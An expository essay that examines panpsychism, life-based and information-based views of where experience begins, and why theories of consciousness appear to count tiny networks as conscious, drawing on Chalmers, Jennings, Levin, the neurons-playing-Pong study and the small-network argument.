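Panpsychists might still be able to work out what particles' experiences are like by starting from human experience. If human experiences consist of the experiences of particles, then the particles' experiences must be of a kind that could make up the taste of mint. Chemists learned a good deal about atoms in a similar way, by asking what atoms would have to be like to form the compounds found in the laboratory.

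### Making a large experience out of small ones

Panpsychists face the combination problem, the question of how small experiences could combine into a larger one. Roelofs calls it "a combination of problems". One of these is the palette problem. People experience an enormous range of colours, smells, sounds, itches and pains, while physicists need only a handful of basic properties, such as mass, charge and spin. Lewtas argues that a Russellian gets roughly one basic quality for each of these properties and that this is far too few. The qualities may also be the wrong ones, because they have to suit the physical roles of properties like charge and spin, and there is no reason why qualities that do so should also be the ones needed to make up the experience of mint.

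Roelofs answers that experiences can blend. When we see a red patch next to a yellow one, we can tell the two colours apart. Roelofs suggests that there are other ways of experiencing red and yellow together in which we can't attend to either separately, and that seeing orange may be one of them. Mint and red might likewise be blends of simpler qualities, which are blends of simpler ones still. A commenter on the post objected that Roelofs's other example, two unfamiliar smells that merge into one, shows only that two chemicals can jointly cause one experience. Roelofs agrees that this is different from blending, but maintains that experiences themselves sometimes blend. That may be so, but it would help panpsychists more to have a rule for working out, from the qualities of a few particles, which mixture would be minty and which would hurt. Nobody has such a rule or knows the particles'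 qualities.

The other main difficulty is that each experience seems to belong to someone. In 1890, William James imagined twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence and think hard about it. However close together they stand, nobody thinks the whole sentence. James thought the same would be true of a hundred feelings packed together. If a feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the other hundred. But the main reason for attributing experience to particles was the promise that such feelings could be deduced.

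Panpsychists have tried several ways out.

- **Layering.** Wilber thinks that the subject at one level becomes an object for the subject at the next, as Curvo explains. The interiors of atoms don't add up to the interior of a molecule. Instead, the molecule experiences the atoms' experiencing. Small subjects therefore never have to merge, but a new subject still has to appear at each level to do the new experiencing, and Curvo concludes that this requires strong emergence.
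- **Transformation.** Lewtas thinks small experiences turn into a larger one and don't survive separately, much as ingredients turn into a meal. Russellians can't say this, because on their view the basic experiences are what give particles their mass and charge, and particles in a brain keep both. Lewtas therefore gives up the Russellian view and treats the experience of a quark as an extra property that need have nothing to do with its mass or charge.
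- **Emergence.** Bruentrup lets new subjects arise that are more than the sum of the old ones. He admits that this seems to spoil the elegance of panpsychism. His defence is that a large experience arising from small ones is a smaller jump than experience arising from none.

Bruentrup's defence has some force, since the step is smaller. But the objection to emergence was that nobody could understand how it happens, and nobody understands this step either. Someone who accepts one unexplained kind of emergence has lost the main reason for rejecting another.

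Curvo reports that in papers published from 2012 on, Coleman himself gives up the small subjects and keeps only their qualities, a position called panqualityism. On this view, matter at the lowest level has qualities like those we experience, perhaps something like redness, but no subject experiences them. A subject exists only where such qualities are organised in the right way. There are then no small points of view to merge, so James's twelve men are no longer a problem.

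On this view, a very simple system such as an electron would have a quality but no experience, because there would be nothing it is like to be one. We would know no better than before which quality it has. We would also have to make sense of qualities that nobody feels. This is perhaps manageable for red, since people commonly think a tomato stays red in a dark cupboard. It is harder for pain because, as Bruentrup remarks in arguing against physicalists, something has to feel like pain to be pain. Coleman also has to explain how organisation turns an unfelt quality into a felt one, which Curvo says requires a deflated idea of what a subject is. If being a subject is only a matter of how a system's parts affect one another, panqualityists have to explain, as physicalists do, why that arrangement should involve anyone feeling anything.

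### A difference that nothing detects

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls panpsychism "ludicrous" if it means that everything is conscious in the full sense, and "empty" if it means only that everything has some faint precursor of mind. Dennett similarly objects that a property ascribed to everything can't explain any difference between things. If electrons in a brain and electrons in a brick both have experience, their experience can't explain why people can feel pain and bricks apparently can't.

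This charge is too strong, because a universal property can explain differences if it varies in amount, as mass does, or in arrangement. Panpsychists say that experience is arranged differently in brains and bricks. But Roelofs explains why people have rich experiences and tables don't by referring to control, coordination and sensitivity to other events. A scientist who believed that experience begins with brains could give the same explanation.

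The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry compares experience to gravity, which is present everywhere although we can't see its effects in very small objects. But a single atom's pull follows from the same law as the Earth's, and many small pulls add up to a noticeable force. If experience were like gravity in this respect, its effects should become noticeable in something the size of a brain, yet most contemporary panpsychists don't expect physicists ever to find such an effect.

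The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that existing data count against conscious particles. She says that a particle with an inner life would have to be able to change inwardly, and that the extra internal states would alter the number of particles seen coming out of collisions. Physicists do count hidden states this way. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the two can annihilate and produce either quarks or muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. At energies where only the three lightest kinds of quark appear, theorists predict about two quark events for every three muon events if each quark has one internal state of a certain sort, and about six if each has three. Experiments give roughly six, which is one reason physicists believe that quarks come in three "colours" (unrelated to ordinary colour). An unknown extra state of the electron should show up in similar ways.

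Russellian panpsychists reply that they aren't adding any states, because an electron's experience is what its charge and spin are in themselves, and physicists have already counted charge and spin. Roelofs says that almost all contemporary panpsychists defer to physicists about causes and add experience only as the inner accompaniment of processes that physicists already describe. Hossenfelder's argument fails against them, but it limits what they can claim. On their view, an electron's experience shouldn't vary unless its physical state does.

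Lewtas's view is more open to challenge from physics because it separates a quark's experience from its physical properties. Lewtas suggests that experience could still make a difference if physical things might change themselves in response to it. If quarks do this everywhere, the effect should appear in collision data. If they do it only inside brains, matter there should behave in ways not predicted by the laws physicists have worked out outside brains.

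Panpsychists can therefore say that experience changes how matter behaves, a change physicists can look for but have not so far reported. Alternatively, they can say that experience lies behind behaviour without changing it, in which case no experiment will count for or against them. Bruentrup says that scientists can ignore intrinsic natures for all practical purposes. The second view is harmless to science, but it leaves no observation that could show whether a bacterium feels anything.

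### Salt and sand

Even if every electron has experience, it doesn't follow that a thermostat does. Under Wilber's rule, wholes such as atoms have interiors, but heaps such as rocks don't. He places groups such as societies in between. Their members interact in a regular way, but the groups themselves aren't self-aware. Leibniz drew a similar line between wholes and heaps around 1700. He thought that the world consists of simple mind-like units, and that one of them has the point of view of your whole body but none has the point of view of a heap of sand.

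To apply the rule, we must be able to recognise a whole. Wilber looks for a lasting pattern that resists disturbance, and for tightly integrated parts. A granite boulder is hard to disturb and keeps its pattern for millions of years, while a cell may fall apart in days, so he must be relying mainly on integration. According to Curvo, Wilber has admitted that his account of the difference between heaps, groups and true wholes leaves a significant gap.

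Skrbina uses table salt to illustrate the difficulty. On Wilber's view, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom each have an interior, but the pair has none while they are apart. When they bond, the resulting molecule has an interior of its own. Skrbina asks how and when that interior appears.

If a sodium atom and a chlorine atom combine to form a new subject of experience, it is hard to say when that subject begins. As the atoms come together, an electron shifts from the sodium to the chlorine, and the resulting opposite charges hold the pair together. The electron's distribution changes continuously with the distance between the atoms. The chemistry therefore doesn't identify a first moment when the pair becomes a whole, and anyone who says the new subject begins at a particular distance has to choose that distance.

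Table salt raises a further problem because it doesn't consist of separate pairs. In a salt crystal, each charged sodium atom has six charged chlorine neighbours at equal distances, and each chlorine has six sodiums, so no sodium belongs to one chlorine in particular. If the wholes are pairs, there is no fact about which pairs they are. If the whole is the crystal, a grain of salt has a point of view, and so presumably does a large block of rock salt, although Wilber says that rocks have no interiors. If neither is a whole, a gas of salt molecules contains subjects that vanish when the gas cools and forms crystals.

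Bruentrup's version of panpsychism at least suggests a test. He thinks a new individual is likely to appear when matter reaches a threshold of complexity, and that it has causal powers beyond those of its parts. He illustrates this with a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. Usually the rules predict everything that happens. But if the squares began to depart slightly from the rules whenever a certain large pattern formed, the pattern would be doing something that its parts don't do by themselves, and an observer could discover this by checking the predictions.

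Salt doesn't seem to pass this test, because chemists can calculate the length and strength of its bond from the same laws that govern other electrons and nuclei. Bruentrup includes quantum entanglement among the possible real cases, since two entangled particles have joint properties that don't follow from the state of either one. But two particles of light can be entangled when they are many kilometres apart, and it would be strange if this were enough to make them a single subject. Ordinary surroundings also tend to destroy entanglement, so it is a poor reason for thinking that a warm, wet brain is one individual and a crystal isn't.

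Roelofs rejects the search for a threshold for consciousness. A long series of slightly different arrangements connects matter arranged like a brain to matter arranged like a table leg, and any place to draw the line would be arbitrary. A property such as being a good listener can have vague boundaries because it depends on degrees of other things. Roelofs argues that a fundamental property can't have vague boundaries, and the philosopher Michael Tye also thinks that experience must have sharp ones. Roelofs concludes that if some combinations of conscious particles are conscious, all of them are, and accepts that this includes tables, the air in a room, the solar system, and Roelofs together with a friend called John.

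The number of subjects grows quickly. Ten particles can form 2<sup>10</sup> − 1, or 1,023, groups, counting single particles, and Roelofs counts each group as conscious. The number for a grain of salt is far too long to write out. Roelofs replies that this doesn't add any experience to the world, just as counting a horse and its two halves doesn't double its weight. On this view, a whole has every experience that its parts have, so a person's toothache also belongs to the whole made up of that person and a table.

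This view is consistent and settles every case at once, but it changes the question about the thermostat. Roelofs admits that people who ask whether fish are conscious want to know whether fish have the kind of consciousness that matters, and that an automatic yes doesn't tell them. The same is true of the thermostat. On this view, it has experience because something in it does, but it would have just as much if someone took it apart.

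### One system inside another

Overlapping systems are also a problem for people who think that only certain arrangements of matter have experience, and Schwitzgebel argues that almost any theory faces it. Suppose that a system is conscious if it meets some condition, such as combining information from many sources and monitoring its own states. A whole animal may meet it, but so may some parts of the animal's brain, and perhaps the half-billion neurons that line a person's gut. A company may meet it too, since it takes in information, keeps track of itself and acts. A theorist can accept all these extra minds, set a threshold, or count only the system that meets the condition most fully, as the exclusion rule of integrated information theory does. Schwitzgebel thinks that each choice has strange consequences that few theorists have worked out, though he doesn't claim that any of them must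 fail.

In *System, Subsystem, Hive*, Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016) describe a three-part problem for anyone who hopes to measure consciousness. A measure that gives a high value for a brain will probably also give one for most of that brain. It will give one for the brain together with something irrelevant, such as a hat, and it may give one for a group of people with conscious brains. Accepting all these results means accepting a huge number of minds. Fekete and colleagues find this bizarre, and say that all our intuitions and data suggest that minds are single and indivisible. But the data come from people who report on one mind at a time, and their reports would be the same if part of a brain were conscious but unable to speak.

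As one remedy, Fekete and colleagues consider applying the measure to every possible selection of a system's parts to see where it peaks. In a normal brain, the highest value might belong to a network across both hemispheres. In a split brain, where surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, there might be a separate peak on each side, which would suggest two minds. Fekete and colleagues regard this as a stopgap. The result is only as trustworthy as the measure, because nobody can check directly whether there are two minds.

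Fekete and colleagues would prefer to find the system's boundary first. Edelman and Fekete had already used the example of the camera chip to argue that experience can't depend on how an outsider interprets a system. Fekete and colleagues apply the same requirement to where the system begins and ends. If there is a subject of experience, its parts must form one system as a matter of fact, not just because someone finds it convenient to group them.

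To find such facts, they compare what a system can do as a whole with what its parts can do separately. They consider every sequence of states the system could go through, given all possible inputs and starting points. A part may have different possible sequences by itself than it has inside the whole. The camera chip fails this test because each diode responds to light in the same way whatever its neighbours do. Two logic gates that feed their outputs into each other do better, since neither would go through the same states if somebody cut the wires.

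This test rules out some heaps without relying on anyone's opinion of them. It also helps with the salt, because it depends on how the charged atoms constrain one another, not on whether we call them a molecule. But mutual influence is very common. The Earth and the Moon affect each other's motion, and this is as much a matter of fact as anything that happens in a brain. Fekete and colleagues intend the test as a condition on measures of consciousness, so they can say that the Earth and the Moon form a real system and use the measure to determine whether it feels anything.

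## Do living cells have a better claim than thermostats?

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers suggests that experience may accompany information processing. He starts with people and asks where experience would disappear as the processing becomes simpler, whereas panpsychists usually start with particles and have trouble explaining human experience.

### Down the scale to a thermostat

Hardly anyone doubts that dogs have experiences, and Chalmers sees little reason to doubt that mice do. A mouse may have almost no sense of self, but it can tell many things apart by sight. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions, and he expects their experience to be correspondingly simpler. He thinks experience would more naturally dwindle to its simplest possible form before it vanished, and that a system with the simplest possible perception is the most likely place to find that form. If experience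 instead vanished at a point where perception was still fairly rich, either complex experience would give way to none in a single step, or some animals would have inner lives much poorer than their perception, and he finds both unlikely.

Chalmers's thermostat has three states: one turns on the heating, one turns on the cooling, and one does neither. If even the simplest systems have experience, the thermostat has three different experiences with no further structure. Chalmers first compares them to seeing all black, all white and all grey, but withdraws the comparison because even a plain grey visual field has far too much structure. He ends up describing such an experience as an unarticulated "flash".

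In a commentary on Dan Lloyd's "What is it Like to Be a Net?", David Chalmers challenges anyone who finds the idea of thermostat experience crazy to name the crucial property that a thermostat lacks. He doesn't claim to have shown that thermostats have experiences. He considers several candidates for the missing property. Requiring the ability to report an experience would exclude cats and dogs, and requiring the ability to think about one's experiences might exclude them too. Complexity isn't enough by itself, because it matters only for what it enables a system to do. When he looks at processes such as human colour vision, their most essential feature seems to be that they make distinctions and use them to control behaviour, which a thermostat also does.

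The argument assumes, as Roelofs does, that a system can't be a borderline case of having experience. It also assumes that a fundamental property ought to be widespread, which matters only to people who already think experience is fundamental. But it depends most on the choice of scale. Chalmers ranks systems by how much information they process, which puts the thermostat a little below the slug. Someone who ranked them by how far they build and repair themselves would put a bacterium near the slug and the thermostat near the kettle. People come at the top of both scales, because we process information and are also alive, so we can't use the human case to choose between them.

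It is also unclear whether a thermostat has exactly three states. The metal strip in an old-fashioned one bends continuously, and we get three states only by counting its different effects on the heating and cooling. Chalmers admits that we can often divide up a system's causes and effects in several slightly different ways, which brings back the problem of overlapping minds. He suspects that a finished theory would need some restriction to prevent this, but guesses that thermostats would still qualify.

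Chalmers briefly considers the objection that a thermostat isn't alive. He finds it hard to see why this should matter in principle, since he has argued that a silicon copy of a brain could be conscious without being alive.

### What a living cell has

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a cell's need to maintain itself gives it an interest in its own continuation, which he called "concern", and that this gives it a subjective point of view. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson, 2022) examines his argument at length. A bacterium constantly replaces the molecules it consists of. Chemical reactions inside it produce its membrane, which holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. If this activity stops, the bacterium falls apart. A thermostat doesn't make its own parts, its owner chooses the temperature, and it comes to no harm if the room falls to five degrees.

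Thompson belongs to the enactive school, which treats mind as continuous with life. Enactive theorists argue that a living cell has to register whether it is getting closer to conditions that would destroy it, and act accordingly. Food is therefore good for a bacterium, whatever any observer thinks. Thompson cautions that something can be good for a cell without feeling good to it, and he complains that Jonas never explains how the first leads to the second. He adds that an immune system or an insect colony may also count as self-sustaining in the enactive sense, although we don't think of either as an individual with feelings.

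Jonas also argued that only a living being can recognise life. Someone who knew only the laws of physics and chemistry would see molecules in motion and no organism. Jonas thought we pick out the organism because we know from our own case what it is to keep oneself going. Thompson has some sympathy for this argument but accepts that it concerns how we come to understand living things, which leaves open whether a swimming bacterium finds anything pleasant.

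The psychologist Arthur Reber, the plant biologist František Baluška and their co-authors defend the "cellular basis of consciousness" (CBC). In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) argue that all living things, and only living things, are conscious and self-aware and have experiences that feel good or bad. They say a bacterium can learn, remember, navigate and make decisions, and they find it inconceivable that a cluster of "dumb" mechanisms run by genes could produce all this. They think feeling comes from the cell's membrane, internal skeleton and receptors working together.

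The best argument Reber and his colleagues give is what they call the emergentist's dilemma. If birds were the first creatures to feel anything, for example, something in their unfeeling ancestors must have changed to bring feeling about, and nobody has said what. If feeling began with the first cell, there is no later starting point to look for. But the first cell developed from chemicals, which on this theory felt nothing, so the same problem arises at the origin of life. They admit this and hope that biologists who study the origin of life will solve the problem.

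Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, object to how the theory's supporters use words. Reber's group deliberately treats consciousness, sentience and cognition as loose synonyms and considers this an advantage, so evidence that a bacterium processes information becomes evidence that it feels. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, also criticises the assumption that a cell's behaviour must be either rigid or conscious. Cells can adjust in many ways, and each adjustment may be as unfelt as a suntan developing. Reber and colleagues also write that consciousness is private by definition and therefore "unsuited to outside measurement", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the data on conscious plants are compelling.

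Anaesthetics look like more promising evidence of feeling, but their effects can be explained without it. Drugs that make people unconscious also stop plants and some single-celled organisms from responding to stimulation. This would be good evidence of feeling if the drugs worked only by removing it. But Robinson and colleagues point out that the drugs act mainly on ion channels and receptors, and also on the cell's internal scaffolding, and that plants have many of the same parts. Blocking a channel stops whatever the channel was doing, so a drug could stop an organism from responding whether or not the organism felt anything.

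The theory has its own combination problem, since a human body contains trillions of cells. Thompson says that Reber and Baluška think each cell keeps its own feelings while contributing to the person's. But a person can be in a coma while most of their cells are alive and healthy, so living cells aren't enough for the person to feel anything. A supporter can reply that the cells go on feeling while the person doesn't, and no examination of the patient could show otherwise.

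The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a weaker and more defensible claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This excludes the thermostat and leaves the bacterium as a candidate. Seth doubts that running the right computation is enough for experience. Digestion requires certain materials, and a computer simulating a stomach doesn't digest anything. If experience depends on life in a similar way, a device that only processes information won't have any.

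Everything we confidently call conscious is alive, but it also has a nervous system and shares ancestors with us, so Seth can't use these examples to show which of the three matters. If Chalmers's silicon brain behaved exactly like a person, even complaining of toothache, Seth would have to explain what metabolism would add.

All this gives cells a slightly better claim than thermostats. Things can go well or badly for a bacterium, as they can for a dog but not for a thermostat, and much of what animals feel seems to concern how well things are going for them. This difference is a reason to investigate cells first, but only a weak reason to think that they feel anything. It would be a much stronger one if feeling helped to explain something that cells do.

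### How a bacterium finds food

The best-understood example is chemotaxis, the way bacteria move towards useful chemicals and away from harmful ones. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by using motors to rotate several long filaments. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run, for about a second. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off again in a more or less random direction. Because the cell can't steer, it can move towards food only by delaying the next tumble when conditions are improving.

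The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the amount of food is nearly the same at both ends. It compares the amount now with the amount a few seconds ago, rather than the amounts at its two ends.

1. Food molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface. This makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active.
2. When the enzyme is active, it adds phosphate to a small protein, which drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. With less activity there are fewer tumbles, so the cell keeps going.
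3. Other enzymes slowly change the receptors. They add small chemical tags called methyl groups when activity is low and remove them when it is high. More tags mean more activity, so this brings activity back towards its usual level.

Binding takes a fraction of a second, while the tags take several seconds to catch up. The number of tags therefore reflects how much food there was a little earlier, and this is the bacterium's whole memory. In a simple mathematical model, *m* is the number of tags, *a* is the activity and *a*<sub>0</sub> is its usual level. The tags then change at the rate

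d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*<sub>0</sub> − *a*),

where *k* sets the speed. The number of tags stops changing only when *a* equals *a*<sub>0</sub>, however much food there is. That is why a bacterium in a uniformly rich broth soon goes back to tumbling at its ordinary rate.

None of these steps requires feeling. Assuming that the bacterium feels pleasure when the activity drops wouldn't improve any prediction about where it swims. The memory doesn't clearly separate a bacterium from a thermostat either. The equation adds up past differences between the usual and actual activity. Engineers build heating controllers that add up past differences between the target and actual temperature, a method called integral control.

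Robinson and colleagues say that a few molecular reactions fully explain how a bacterium decides where to go, which leaves no place for consciousness. This goes too far because, as Chalmers argues, a complete account of the reactions in a human brain would not mention consciousness either, yet we still feel pain. They also say that a bacterium makes no choices, because its current state determines what it does. People who think that our brain states determine our actions could say the same about us.

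The chemistry shows that chemotaxis isn't good evidence of feeling. We have other grounds for believing in human experience, starting with our own, but the case for bacteria rests largely on their behaviour. Thompson asks those who believe cells feel to show that feeling explains this behaviour better than responsiveness without feeling does, and so far they haven't.

Reber's group might have a better case if bacteria could learn to associate one thing with another. Robinson and colleagues say there is no convincing evidence that they can. Some bacteria do respond to a change in, say, temperature by preparing for the change in oxygen that usually comes with it. But the individual bacterium doesn't learn this connection, which natural selection produced over many generations.

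Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, argue that people and other animals can unconsciously do much of what bacteria do. Thompson replies that an unconscious adjustment of posture still takes place in a conscious creature, and that we should judge a bacterium as a whole. He has a point, because a human reflex can't prove that a bacterium feels nothing. But it shows that sensing and responding don't always come with a feeling about what is sensed.

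Thompson finds both the case for feeling in all living things and the case for restricting it to animals inconclusive. He notices that even careful writers rely on how bacteria look to them. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith considered what bacteria do and concluded that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson, who watched films of microorganisms with the biologist Lynn Margulis, easily sees feeling in them.

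### Jennings and Loeb

Biologists disagreed about this for similar reasons around 1900. The physiologist Jacques Loeb wanted to explain the movements of simple animals as tropisms, in which a stimulus forces the body to turn. On his account, light that is stronger on one side of an animal makes the muscles on its two sides work unequally, and the animal turns until both sides get equal light. He described caterpillars that crawled to the bright end of a glass tube and starved there with food just behind them.

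The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings spent years watching single-celled organisms and thought tropisms didn't explain most of what he saw. When *Paramecium* hits an obstacle, it backs up, turns towards the same side of its own body wherever the obstacle is, and tries again, sometimes several times before it gets past. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to a surface, has more varied responses. When Jennings released a stream of red dye grains onto it, it first bent away. As the grains kept coming, it reversed the beating of its tiny hairs, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke free and swam off. Its response to the same stimulus depended on what had already happened.

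In 1906, Jennings wrote that if an amoeba were as large as a dog, we would attribute pleasure, pain, hunger and desire to it on exactly the same basis as we do to a dog, and that this would help us predict its behavior. But he also wrote that observation and experiment can't verify or refute any statement about consciousness in animals. His comparison with the dog therefore supports only what Dennett later called the intentional stance.

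Loeb's test for consciousness was associative memory, roughly the ability to learn that one thing goes with another. In the 1910s, the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. and an assistant built a machine with a light-sensitive cell on each side that followed a person carrying a lamp around a dark room. Loeb took the machine as support for his account of insects that fly into flames. If the machine had no feeling, then following a light doesn't require feeling, but that doesn't show that moths have none.

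Later work on *E. coli* fits Jennings's view of how simple organisms move better than it fits Loeb's. The bacterium tries one direction after another and keeps going longer in those that turn out well, rather than being turned directly toward its food. But the explanation is as mechanical as Loeb wanted. Biologists have largely settled the two men's disagreement about how such organisms move without getting any closer to knowing whether any of these organisms feel anything.

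### Goals in cells and in lists of numbers

The biologist Michael Levin wants researchers to settle questions about goals by experiment instead of by intuition. He borrows a criterion from William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet behind a card just press against the card, but Romeo looks for another way to reach Juliet when a wall separates them. Levin counts a system as intelligent to the extent that it can reach the same goal by different means, and he tests this by putting obstacles in its way.

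Cells in a developing body do well on such tests. In one study, Levin and his colleagues disrupted tadpoles' development so that their eyes, jaws and other facial parts were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, these parts moved along unusual paths, and most ended up roughly where they belonged. If the cells had just followed a fixed list of movements, the frogs' faces would have been as scrambled as the tadpoles'.

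Levin then tried the same approach with something far simpler. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, he, Taining Zhang and Adam Goldstein studied three standard procedures for putting numbers in order. A central program normally moves the numbers, but in this study each number in a list of 100 followed its own local rule, such as swapping places with a neighbour if the two were in the wrong order. The researchers made some numbers unable to move, like damaged cells, and observed how this affected the sorting. They looked for "delayed gratification", in which a list becomes less orderly for a while and then more orderly than before. They also mixed numbers that followed different rules, and found that numbers with the same rule tended to cluster partway through the sorting. In one combination, the share of neighbours with matching rules rose from about 50 per cent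 to about 70 per cent and then fell back.

Sorting four numbers shows how little delayed gratification requires. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. Swapping the 4 and the 1, which are in the wrong order, gives 2, 1, 4, 3, where only one pair is right. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 3, 4, where all three are right. The number of correct pairs fell before it rose, although no swap used any information about the final order.

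The test is still useful because it gives "goal-directed" a meaning that different researchers can check, and it can reveal unexpected abilities. But it measures how a system gets from one arrangement to another. Passing shows that a list can recover from certain obstacles, and we don't have to suppose that it felt anything to explain this. The same is true of the tadpole's cells. They may have a better claim to feeling than a list does, but only because they are alive, which we knew before the test.

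### Neurons playing Pong

An operational definition causes more trouble when people already associate the defined word with experience. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, taught neurons in a dish to play a version of the video game Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They grew mouse and human neurons on grids of electrodes, with about a million cells on each grid, according to *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the project.

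Eight electrodes delivered electrical pulses to the cells to signal where the ball was. The location of the pulses indicated the ball's height, and their rate, from 4 to 40 per second, gave further information about its position. Activity recorded from other areas of the dish moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst of pulses. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball set off in a random direction. Kagan's team expected the cells to organise their activity to avoid the unpredictable signals, which meant hitting the ball.

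The main experiment consisted of 399 sessions.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions |
|---|---:|
| Human neurons | 138 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 |
| Neurons that received no information about the game | 42 |
| Electrodes in nutrient fluid, without cells | 80 |
| Random noise in a computer simulation | 38 |

The researchers compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first five minutes with the average in the last fifteen. Only the neurons that received information about the game improved. The human neurons began worse than the dishes without cells, but in the later period both human and mouse neurons did better than every control group, with the human neurons slightly ahead. This is good evidence that the cultures changed their activity in response to the game. That change doesn't require anything like a wish to win, because unpredictable pulses might disrupt whatever activity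 led to a miss, while activity that led to a hit carried on. A bacterium finds food in much the same way, by tumbling more often as conditions get worse.

Kagan and colleagues said that such cultures would meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They are probably right, but the *E. coli* described above also meets this definition, as does a thermostat that learns when its owners usually come home. Most people who read that neurons in a dish are sentient, however, will take it to mean that the neurons can feel.

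In March 2023, thirty researchers published an objection in *Neuron*, the journal that had carried the study. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* that the article had drawn enthusiastic media coverage and a widespread negative reaction from scientists. When the study first appeared, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that she liked the work, but that it showed "simple" circuit responses. Kagan's team answered the objection by calling for agreed definitions and inviting other scientists to help write them. Seth now avoids the word "sentience", because some researchers use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

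Agreed definitions would prevent some misunderstandings, but they wouldn't settle whether the dish has experiences. If it does, the most likely reason is that it contains the kind of living neurons found in brains that feel, which were there before anyone connected the dish to Pong.

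## Why do theories of consciousness count very small networks as conscious?

Several leading theories of consciousness don't mention living neurons like those in Kagan's dish, and focus on how signals pass between parts of a system. Researchers developed these theories mainly by comparing what happens in a person's brain with and without a particular experience. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) describes a typical experiment, in which a screen briefly shows an arrow and then a second arrow that masks it. With the right timing, people don't see the first arrow, yet they respond faster to the second when both point the same way. The brain evidently processes the first arrow even when the person doesn't see it, so a theorist has to explain what else happens when the person does.

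According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those that turn sounds into words, which work largely separately. They compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. On this theory, information is conscious when the workspace broadcasts it.

Signals from the eye first pass forward through a series of visual areas in the brain, and later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a person consciously sees something when these return signals begin.

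In David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious if and only if the person represents themselves as being in it. On this theory, someone who misses the first arrow has a state that registers it but no thought that they are seeing it.

None of these conditions includes a body, a language or a minimum number of neurons. The same person sees the arrow on one trial and misses it on the next. Their body, language and number of neurons stay the same between trials, so these can't explain the difference, and theorists have no reason to include them. A system that lacks a body, a language and most of a brain may therefore meet the condition too.

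### A workspace with six units

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, worked out how few neurons several theories require. Two neurons connected in both directions are enough for theories based on recurrence, and three connected neurons that fire in step are enough for theories based on synchrony. Some theories require a competition whose winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs, which takes seven neurons: three inputs, three competitors and one that controls vigilance. Herzog and colleagues argue that for each theory they consider, some very small network meets the conditions without being conscious.

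Doerig and colleagues extended the argument to global workspace theory. They say that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace are enough, but they don't give a wiring diagram. One possible network starts with four units, each either on or off, which all update together at each time step.

| Unit | Condition for switching on |
|---|---|
| Light detector | Its sensor registers bright light, and the sound store was off at the last tick |
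| Sound detector | Its sensor registers a loud sound, and the light store was off at the last tick |
| Light store | The light detector was on at the last tick, and the sound store was off |
| Sound store | The sound detector was on at the last tick, and the light detector and light store were both off |

The detectors are the periphery and the stores are the workspace. Each store feeds its output back into itself, which keeps it on for five ticks until fatigue switches it off. Each store also sends its output to both detectors. When the light store is on, the light detector responds even to dim light and the sound detector doesn't respond. The sound store has the opposite effects.

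Suppose a light flashes once at tick 1 and a bell starts ringing at tick 3. The flash switches on the light detector, which switches on the light store at tick 2. The store stays on until the end of tick 6. It blocks the sound detector, so the detector doesn't respond to the bell until tick 8. The sound store comes on at tick 9.

This network has specialised parts that compete, a workspace that holds the winner's signal, and a broadcast that changes what every specialised part does. It also has a crude version of people's tendency to miss something in plain view when they are absorbed in something else. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, modelled this tendency with a "minimal network" of their own, hoping to clarify some basic processes in the brain.

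The four units also meet Lamme's condition, because signals travel from the detectors to the stores and back. Adding two more units makes the network a candidate for consciousness under higher-order theory. One is a light monitor, which comes on whenever the light store was on at the last tick, and the other is a sound monitor, which does the same for the sound store. When the light monitor is on, it represents the network as registering light. Doerig and colleagues point out that if a higher-order thought is just the second stage of a two-stage computation, any two-stage computer program has higher-order thoughts.

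The six-unit network meets a loose version of all three conditions. A student could build it from a few cheap electronic parts. If any one of these conditions is sufficient for experience, the device has an experience when the bell rings.

### Three ways to answer the objection

The philosopher Henry Shevlin turns this kind of example into a general argument in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*.

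1. According to some theory, any system with a certain mechanism has conscious states.
2. Someone could build or design a simple system that has the mechanism.
3. This simple system is not conscious.
4. The mechanism is therefore not sufficient for consciousness, and the theory is false.

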